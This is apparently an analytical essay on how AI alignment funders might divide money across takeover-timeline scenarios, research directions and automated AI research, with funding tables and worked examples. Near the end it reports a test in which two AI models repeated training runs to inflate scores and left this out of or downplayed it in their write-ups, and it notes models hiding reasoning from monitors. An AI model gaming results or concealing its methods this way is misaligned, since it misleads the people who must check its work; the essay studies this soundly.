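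The note covers three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, today's leading American companies are probably still ahead, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, the leading companies may have changed, China could be in front, and society has had a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower, which leaves more time to use AI labour for safety.

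Preventing a takeover is more valuable if the future that follows is better. The note's authors, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, therefore estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover for each date. They multiplied the chances of avoiding four other problems:

1. a group of fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources
2. another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic
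3. power going to people whose values are not good enough
4. people failing to think through their values or to reach good compromises.

The results, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, were as follows.

| Date | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is much more pessimistic, mainly about whether people with good enough values will have power. But both estimates make the 2035 future the best, worth roughly 30–50% more than the 2027 one. The 2027 future suffers most from the danger that a few people seize power, and the 2045 future from the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which makes the gap with 2035 slightly smaller.)

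These numbers are very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. The method is more useful than the figures. If a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, work on the 2027 scenario would have higher leverage only if it reduced risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

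Forethought suggests that experienced people who can start work immediately may well pass that test, because a world with only a year or two left will be short of talent. Funders, by contrast, need years to spend tens of billions of dollars well, since organisations have to form and new researchers have to learn. With more time, funders may also be able to pay for large amounts of trustworthy AI labour. Forethought therefore suggests that direct workers focus on shorter timelines and funders on dates closer to 2035.

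That advice fits a funder with $30 million less well than one with billions, because the smaller sum could go quickly to a few existing teams. The note also appeared when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now little more than one year away, so a researcher who needs eighteen months to produce something useful for that scenario no longer has enough time.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists more considerations for prioritising short or longer timelines. Work for short timelines has less competition, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Switching to a longer plan if AI takes longer than expected is also easier than speeding up a long plan at the end. Planning for longer timelines suits junior people who will have more influence later, and work that has to happen in sequence. Governments may also be more willing to regulate AI if timelines are longer.

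Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous AI is overall. If the risk is low, most of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, when nobody has time to prepare, so work on those timelines can prevent the most harm. If the risk is very high, the world may have a realistic chance only on longer timelines, so it makes sense to prepare for those. Optimists may therefore have more reason than pessimists to work on short timelines.

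Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks powerful AI has a 30% chance of arriving. But Delaney says people should still specialise in different dates. Someone at a leading AI company should focus on very short timelines, and a high-school student on longer ones, even if they agree about the probabilities.

### How much a long project loses

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI. His median is 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. The best project available to someone is often several times better than the next best, so a 20% loss may not change which project they should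 choose.

The same calculation reduces the value of long projects much more when timelines are shorter. A commenter on Ord's essay, who favoured a focus on short timelines, put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, so a five-year project would keep half its value. If the chance were one in three every year, the five-year project would keep only 13% of its value, while a one-year project would keep 67%. The five-year project would then have to be about five times as valuable to be the better choice.

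The commenter also thought that work for short timelines remains useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines is less often useful if AI arrives soon. This is plausible for a monitoring tool that a company could improve every year, but less so for basic theory, because a field that postpones it until timelines look long loses years it can't recover.

Ord repeated the case for long projects in an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and included alternatives to current alignment methods among the work worth starting. He wants people to specialise so that somebody prepares for each plausible date, because if everyone prepares for the same one, the field would have nothing ready for any other. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare opportunity to build something over ten years shouldn't abandon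 it.

### Splitting $30 million between three dates

How much money each date should get depends partly on how likely it is. Suppose the funder gives a 20% chance to the 2027 scenario, 50% to 2035 and 30% to 2045, and uses Taylor's values. Suppose also that each doubling of the money aimed at a date reduces takeover risk on that date by the same amount, whichever date it is. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by its value. For 2027 that product is 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042, out of a total of 0.219 for the three dates, so 2027 gets 19% of the money.

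If news then doubles the probability of 2027 to 40%, and the other two shrink in proportion, the split changes as follows.

| Date | Original probability | Money | New probability | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | $5.8 million | 40% | $11.6 million |
| 2035 | 50% | $18.5 million | 37.5% | $14.0 million |
| 2045 | 30% | $5.8 million | 22.5% | $4.4 million |

Doubling the probability roughly doubles the money for 2027, but 2035 still gets the largest share. MacAskill's values give a similar result, with the money for 2027 rising from $4.7 million to $10 million. If money for 2027 is only half as effective, because there is so little time to spend it well, doubling the probability raises the 2027 amount from $3.2 million to $7.2 million on Taylor's values.

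The gradual shift depends on diminishing returns. If every extra dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder should spend all $30 million on the 2035 scenario, even if the probability of 2027 doubled. Once that probability passed about 45%, the funder should spend everything on the 2027 scenario instead.

A minimum cost for each direction also complicates the split. If a direction aimed at 2027 needs $7.5 million to achieve anything, the original $5.8 million would be wasted unless another funder added to it. The new $11.6 million would pay for one such direction but not two.

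## How the alignment field divides its people and money

Real funders face the same choices as the hypothetical funder with $30 million, but with far more money. Thirteen of them expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, which includes policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research.

### Thirteen funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much each of the thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The figures combine published totals with best guesses by Manifund, which runs a website where people post funding proposals in public.

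| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven others | $138 million | 7% |

A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share and add up the squares:

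H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₃²

Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. Four funders with 25% each have an effective number of 4. For the thirteen funders in 2026, H is 0.33 and the effective number is 3.0. For the eight that gave money in 2025, according to Manifund's figures, the effective number was 1.8, because Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the total. Funding has therefore become less concentrated, even though Coefficient Giving has more than doubled its spending.

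The funders are less independent than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and gave about $5 million to a smaller fund on the list. Counting that money as Coefficient Giving's lowers the effective number of funders slightly, to 2.9.

More importantly, the table leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Those teams employ many alignment researchers, but the companies don't publish what they spend on the teams. The effective number also measures only how many funders there are, and they can support more or fewer research directions than there are funders.

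### What the field works on

The breadth of the research itself is harder to measure. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 into 18 directions. The events include publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Not counting grants and other funding, 82 events took place in 2024 or later.

| Direction | Events since 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 26 | 32% |
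| Interpretability (studying models' internal workings) | 12 | 15% |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities) | 12 | 15% |
| Robustness (making models hard to trick or break) | 9 | 11% |
| Model organisms (training models to misbehave in order to study them) | 6 | 7% |
| All others | 17 | 21% |

The effective number of directions is between 4.9 and 6.1, depending on how the last 17 events are spread among the remaining directions. That is far fewer than 18, but it doesn't suggest that the field has committed entirely to one idea. The count is crude because it gives a new law the same weight as the founding of a three-person laboratory.

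Other measures give very different results. Interpretability accounts for 15% of recent events but only about $1 million, or 0.1%, of the $764 million in grants that the dataset lists individually. This is probably partly because companies pay for much of this research themselves and many grants support whole organisations without naming a direction. The largest category of grants is field-building, which includes fellowships and training programmes. It received $326 million, or 43% of the total, and assigning that money to research directions would require tracking what the people it funded went on to work on.

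Counting papers can overstate how much alignment research is being done. Papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, because the technique had become a standard part of building AI. Most of those papers probably have little to do with alignment.

Manifund has also built Trace, a much larger database of grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants since 2003. An AI system assigned most of the subject labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Some of the totals are also estimates. For example, Trace lists an estimated $47 million in grants from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but has individual records for only 9% of that amount. The database is useful for finding out who funds whom, but it is weak evidence of what share of funding goes to each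 kind of alignment research.

Training programmes give some evidence of how the field divides its people. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in December 2026 and labelled each with its research themes. Garg regards these projects as bets by senior researchers on what newcomers should work on, so they may predict the field's future breadth better than old grants do. But the sample leaves out researchers who don't mentor, and a theme with ten student projects could look larger than one with two full-time teams.

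All these categories group research by subject, but whether approaches fail together depends on the assumptions they share. Dung and Mai found that three alignment techniques with different names had almost the same weaknesses. A field with eighteen subjects could therefore rely on three or four assumptions, and none of these datasets would show it.

### Sixty projects for £27 million

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is the closest real example of the thirty-project plan. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund began in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million, about $36 million, as companies, charities and other governments joined. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant is therefore about £450,000, or $600,000.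 UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

UK AISI judged every application on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and practical usefulness, and on the team's ability. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers examined them.

The government's grant listing for *The Alignment Project* says that today's methods are probably insufficient for future systems and that no single discipline will solve the problem. Three of the funded projects show how varied the work is.

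- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives that surround AI systems in use. One of their topics is memory, since a developer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with a person.
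- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to predict what kind of model they will get and steer training towards a safer one.

These projects are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The optimiser could still work even if the economists have misunderstood how AI systems respond to incentives. But all three projects need much more work before a company could use them. The Stanford team has to show that its optimiser works at a meaningful scale, then that predictable training helps with alignment. A company would also have to trust the optimiser enough to use it in a very expensive training run. Three years is not much time if those steps have to happen in order.

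OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the fund, gives another reason for breadth in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It argues that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It particularly wants "uncorrelated work" that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. This division of labour is sensible, so it can be right for a fund to be broad and for a company to concentrate. The argument also suits OpenAI, which can support unusual ideas without changing its own research.

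The number of applications is some evidence against Kidd's view that a shortage of research leads is the main limit on new teams. Hundreds of people were willing to lead an alignment project, and UK AISI thought 101 of the proposals were good enough to develop further. But many applicants were probably new to alignment and may have lacked the detailed picture of what could go wrong that Kidd considers essential. UK AISI offered an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with, which could partly make up for that.

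The programme lacks a second stage. When UK AISI announced the awards, it planned to open another round that summer. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Unless another funder supports it, a successful project may run out of money just when it becomes worth expanding.

### $160 million for one organisation

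Coefficient Giving made the opposite choice with Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to combine alignment theory with careful experiments, using AI systems to do part of the reasoning. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

| | Alignment Project | Resolution |
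|---|---|---|
| Total | About $36 million | $160 million |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Source of money | A coalition of governments, companies and charities | Coefficient Giving alone, to start with |
| How the funder chose | Open call and expert review | Direct discussions, with approval within six weeks |
| Conditions | Individual project plans and budgets | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |

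Resolution gives two reasons for acting now. The best AI systems have recently become able to make real progress on theoretical questions. Theory also offers more ways to check an answer than experimental work in which researchers try to raise a score. If both are true, automation could help most with theory, which has traditionally been the slowest kind of alignment research.

The second reason is only partly convincing. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe the systems companies will build. A correct proof about an idealised agent might still offer developers no protection. Resolution also plans to run experiments, which should help, although it has ruled out large training runs.

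Resolution also wants a "critical mass" of researchers who work on related areas and communicate constantly. This plan conflicts with Soares's claim that strong alignment researchers don't stack, which implies that many of them in one organisation would mostly pursue separate projects. Resolution is betting that its researchers will solve problems that sixty scattered teams would not. Nobody has enough evidence to settle this yet, but Resolution's output over the next two years should help.

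The conditions on the last $52 million of the grant protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computing power that Resolution can't use. They don't depend on research results, so Resolution could hire quickly, pursue a bad idea and still qualify for the rest. That is reasonable if useful results will take several years, but it leaves Coefficient Giving less protected if it is wrong about the research.

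Resolution has several research areas, so the grant doesn't put everything into one direction. The $160 million is also about 9% of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. The same share of the imaginary funder's budget would be $2.6 million. The field as a whole can stay fairly broad despite one very large grant, especially if most other researchers are doing experiments rather than theory.

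OpenAI's Superalignment team is an earlier example of the risk of relying on one organisation. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

*A genealogy of AI safety* describes this as the loss of the main institution behind scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI work that people can't easily check. The loss is little evidence of whether the research would have succeeded. But a direction that depends on one organisation can fail because of a dispute or a resignation, a risk that the models of independent bets leave out. Resolution avoids some of OpenAI's problems because it is a non-profit with no AI product to compete with its research,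 but it still has one leadership team and, for now, one funder.

### Funders in between

Most AI safety grants are much smaller than Resolution's, and many are smaller than the Alignment Project's. The following averages come mainly from Manifund's figures.

| Funder | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, up to November 2026 | 1,276 | $9.15 million | $7,000 |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | 33 | $1 million | $30,000 |
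| Manifund, 2025 | 144 | $6 million | $42,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | 27 | $10 million | $370,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round of 2026 | 115 | $63 million | $550,000 |
| Alignment Project | 60 | $36 million | $600,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 232 | $409 million | $1.8 million |

The smallest grants mostly help people enter the field or try something for a few months. BlueDot Impact, for example, pays people to move into AI safety and usually decides on applications within two weeks. These grants may lead to new research directions, but a $7,000 grant can't support one for long.

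The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives each of about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants, which they can approve without waiting for the fund's main round. This makes it easier to find support for an unusual proposal, since the applicant has to convince one person instead of a committee. Funders who read the same papers tend to choose the same directions, and dividing the decisions this way is a practical response, though it works less well if the people making the grants all come from the same small community.

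ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is more concentrated. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $74 million of its grants. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pursues one central idea, that developers should be able to obtain mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, but pays different teams to work on different parts. Having several teams makes it more likely that the programme will get past the hardest parts if the idea is right but difficult, though it won't help much if the idea is wrong.

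Coefficient Giving funds work in several ways. In 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research, letting applicants suggest the projects. In September 2026 it launched a search for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) says that no one is responsible for some critical problems. According to Manifund, a founder can receive $200,000 to $2 million to start, then $2 million to $20 million, and finally $20 million to over $200 million to expand.

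Tailwind therefore has the later stages that the Alignment Project lacks, but founders may not reach them in time. A founder who needs a year at each of the first two stages would reach the third with one year of a three-year horizon left.

Existing organisations can expand faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which tests ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

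Short timelines are one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for these larger grants. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money now is worth more to them than money in two years. One of its teams works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the others organise their work by topic and prepare for a range of dates. This is close to the division between dates that Forethought and Ord recommend, but within a single funder.

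Short timelines are a clearer reason to spend sooner than to fund fewer organisations. Coefficient Giving could also respond to them by immediately giving 160 teams $1 million each. It prefers to give generously to teams it already trusts, which is sensible if it can recognise the best ones. Studies of science funding have found diminishing returns, which is some reason to doubt this approach, although alignment teams increasingly need money for computing power.

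### Betting on rare successes

Many AI safety funders practise what they call hits-based giving. They accept that most grants may achieve little, because they expect a few great successes to justify the whole programme. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, popularised the phrase.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses this idea to defend a programme that lets chosen individuals give away money as they see fit. Its main example is a $143,000 grant in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a small research organisation. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which then received its $160 million.

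With $30 million, a funder could make about 210 grants of roughly $140,000 each. If each had an independent 1% chance of becoming a hit, there would be an 88% chance of at least one hit. Three grants of $10 million would each need about a 50% chance of becoming a hit to match that. So hits-based giving can favour many small grants, if the funder can find 210 promising recipients and a hit can later get more money from someone else.

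But hits-based giving can equally well justify the grant to Resolution, because it supports accepting a high chance of failure without specifying how large each grant should be. A funder who thinks a breakthrough needs fifty researchers and a lot of computing power won't get one by making 210 small grants.

A low hit rate also makes failure hard to recognise. If a programme produces an average of one hit per hundred grants, there is a 61% chance that its first 50 grants will produce none. It would then look the same as a programme that will never produce one. Funders with short horizons will rarely make enough grants to tell the difference.

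The Timaeus example has two other weaknesses as evidence. A large grant shows that another funder was impressed, but it doesn't show that the research will make AI safer. Also, almost three years passed between the first grant and the $160 million, so a similar organisation started today could reach that size only at the end of a funder's three-year horizon.

### More money than people to give it away

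Funders may soon have much more to spend. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and it includes giving to all causes. If 1% of the money went to alignment research, the field would receive about $400 million a year.

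Few people work on giving this money away. Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff for AI resilience and expects to make $250 million in grants. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more.

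Its recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly over $100 million. The hypothetical funder's three-year budget would be at the low end of what one such employee might direct in that first year.

This shortage pushes funders to concentrate their grants, regardless of which research is best. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025. It would have to make about 1,700 to give away $1 billion in grants as small as the Alignment Project's. A grant of $20 million takes more work to assess than one of $600,000, but surely not 33 times as much. A funder with too few staff will therefore tend to make larger grants to organisations it already knows.

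Some people are trying to make small grants easier. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposed a public database of projects, with reviews and recommendations that any funder could use, and the idea was tested with $1 million in small grants. According to Manifund, that round received 581 applications and funded 33. Demand for small grants is clearly high, though these figures don't show how many of the other 548 applications deserved one.

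Coefficient Giving has also simplified its grantmaking process, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals saves time, which is valuable under short timelines, but it also gives fewer people a chance to notice a mistake.

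Even with enough grantmakers, new organisations would need time to hire and train people. For someone who expects superintelligence by 2028, money that arrives after the listings could easily be too late to start new research directions. It could still pay for computing power and AI labour, which researchers can use much sooner.

Relying on AI wealth also exposes many organisations to the same risk, even when their research directions are unrelated. If AI companies' share prices fell sharply, many donors would have less to give at once. Something similar happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had announced $18.7 million in AI safety grants in half a year, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. The money stopped, and some recipients had to pay back what they had already received.

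### Interpretability changes course

Interpretability has attracted many researchers. Its most ambitious version aims to reverse-engineer a model completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and explaining how they produce its behaviour. Success would be extremely valuable because people could look for dangerous goals directly instead of guessing at them from what the model does. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 34 papers on this kind of work in 2020 and 657 in 2025.

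Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had switched to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses specific problems that matter for making AGI go well and that it is especially suited to solve, and it measures its progress with experiments.

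Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had spent the past year shifting from its long-term programme towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates why models misbehave and looks for signs of misalignment that models don't put into words.

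Part of the reason is that the alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's internal activity would give developers a second method with different weaknesses.

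Anthropic's change is consistent with the earlier models, in which shorter projects become the better choice as a deadline gets closer and only finished work counts. Someone with three years left could complete two 18-month projects and use what they learned from the first to choose the second. Full reverse-engineering might take longer than that, even if it is possible. The two announcements give the teams' reasons for changing their plans, but they are not evidence that the new approach will make advanced systems safer.

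Researchers still disagree about how far interpretability should move from ambitious to pragmatic work. In a May 2026 exchange, Braun wanted more ambition, while Shlegeris stressed the other safety work that the same people could do instead. Shlegeris's point is stronger when timelines are short and skilled researchers are scarce, but weaker for someone joining the field after most teams have become pragmatic, because ambitious work may then have too few people.

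The ambitious version may also be easier than it seemed. Many researchers believed that models pack several unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the models very hard to reverse-engineer. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that this mostly doesn't happen. Cammarata examined the neurons of the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa calls the idea a working hypothesis and its most optimistic version highly speculative.

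If Cammarata is right, progress was slow partly because of researchers' tools rather than the direction itself. In Wu's model, an abandoned approach deserves another try in that situation, but restarting it would be difficult if everyone who knew how to pursue it had moved on. A funder could guard against this fairly cheaply by paying two or three small teams to continue the ambitious work, much as Los Alamos kept a few people on implosion. The larger teams could then return to it quickly if the early results held up.

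## Research done by AI systems

Most of the comparisons so far assume that people do the research. AI systems already do some of it, and a funder can expect them to do much more within three years. An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, carries out and writes up research with little human help. Running a thousand of them for a month would add a lot of research capacity and use little of the time left, which is impossible with newly hired people.

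### What cheap AI labour changes

In the capacity model, $30 million buys 150 tests at $200,000 each, and under the square-root rule the funder should cover about twelve directions. If automated researchers cut the cost of a test to $20,000, the same money buys 1,500 tests. The funder should then cover about 39 directions with about 39 tests each, which roughly triples both the number of directions and the number of tests in each.

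The case for breadth is stronger if AI labour lowers the minimum funding a direction needs. In the earlier threshold example, 12 units of money paid for four directions at 3 units each, with a 34% chance of success. If AI labour cuts the minimum to 1 unit, the funder can back twelve directions, with a 72% chance of success. But if the 3 units mostly pay for a large training run, AI labour hardly changes the minimum, and the funder should still back four.

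AI labour can also favour depth, because it may allow slow research directions to finish in time. A direction that needs six rounds of eight months takes four years. If people's work fills six months of each round and a training run fills the other two, AI that does the people's part ten times faster cuts the total to about 16 months. If the training run takes seven of the eight months, the total falls to about 43 months, which is too long for a three-year horizon.

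AI labour could speed up mathematical theory more than it speeds up experiments on large models, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is partly a bet that it will.

Where research does need experiments, computing power soon becomes the limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

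labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. The exponents behind this estimate describe AI development in general, and nobody knows the right ones for alignment. But a funder that paid for AI researchers and not for their experiments would probably get less progress than it expected, especially if the experiments were spread over more research directions.

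Experts also have to check which of the AI systems' results are correct. Suppose automated researchers test 200 ideas, of which four work. They report success on those four and, wrongly, on a tenth of the others. At a week per report, one expert would need almost half a year to check the roughly 24 reports and find the four good ideas. If the AI researchers wrongly reported success on half of the ideas that don't work, checking the 102 reports would take about two years. The people who can do this checking are mostly the research leads whom Kidd already thought too scarce.

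### Leaving research for AI to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that research that would take people decades keeps its value even if timelines are short, because AI systems could continue it. When AI systems become able to do alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory gives people something to ask for. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are worth pursuing.

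Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions. Interpretability and methods for safely using untrusted AI systems are more likely to be useful soon, so the case for them depends less on this argument. The argument requires a period in which AI can do good research and people can still direct it, but it doesn't require long timelines to be likely.

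The five-year project discussed earlier keeps considerably more of its value if unfinished work is worth something. With a one-in-three chance each year that the horizon ends, the project keeps 13% of its value if unfinished work is worthless, and about 30% if unfinished work is worth a fifth as much as finished work.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody has to choose to assign AI systems to the research. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a research direction, their AI workforce is unlikely to pursue it, and the earlier human work will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help, to prepare to supervise AI researchers, and to delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort. The advice about credibility could narrow the range of research,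 since unusual directions are the hardest to make widely accepted.

John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less. He reasoned that no company had a large, lasting lead, so outsiders could continue their own research as long as one leading company kept selling access to models nearly as good as its best. He concluded that researchers should learn to use AI systems productively for research and worry less about persuading companies.

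Lucas Teixeira pointed out that AI companies control most of the computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may use more of that power for their own projects than for serving customers, and outside researchers would fall behind. Teixeira also argued that speeding up alignment research doesn't help if the development of dangerous AI speeds up even more. Wentworth replied that several companies had plenty of computing power, and doubted that a lack of it would hold alignment research back.

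Both could be right about different research directions. A mathematician with a subscription to a good model can do a lot without a data centre, but a team that needs to train large models can't. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that if AI progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in public access could leave both with models as far behind the newest ones as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Charbel-Raphaël, who also works on AI safety, agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but estimated that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Working on theory leaves less time for current systems and policy. The theory may also be wrong, and giving it to an AI could then entrench bad ideas. Researchers who have spent years on long-term work also have a motive to believe arguments for continuing it. The tenfold figure is a guess, but it is close to the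 result of the five-year example if unfinished work is assumed to have no value.

There is some evidence that a little human direction has a large effect on research done by AI systems. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent was given a research area in one or two sentences, then chose its own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. Those sentences affected what kind of research it did. AI reviewers rated the five papers low on novelty, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter. These findings fit Nesov's view that people's partial understanding will be useful, although following a short instruction is much easier than completing a theory.

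The argument supports funding many research directions at low cost. A funder could spend $3 million on ten small teams and have each write down its direction's central problem, what it had already tried and how to recognise a solution. One commenter on Nesov's essay thought a way to check an approach was among the most important things to hand over to the AI that takes over the work. Such a check would also protect people who don't fully trust that AI.

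### Inventing a new method

Whether AI can take over long-term research depends partly on whether it can come up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

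On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and some of the gain came from tactics Epoch considered out of scope. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives 2% for Fable 5, practically no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by luck, and their logged reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A funder that ran 200 such projects would need to check far more than the final reports.

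Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper. They still didn't fully match it, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as coming up with one.

The comparison sets a high standard, because the human method is a published success and most people who try to invent a training method also fail. An AI that matched such a method once in twenty attempts could still be extremely useful if somebody could recognise the success. Epoch also says that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and developers have released stronger models since the test.

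### Six days with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at UK AISI, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable.

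Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken software and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers who ran the study rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the experiments were poorly justified and the conclusions went far beyond the evidence.

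The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. They therefore ended with their weakest ideas and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts noticed. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Unlike Epoch's test, the study found no significant attempts to inflate results, and the agents often dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

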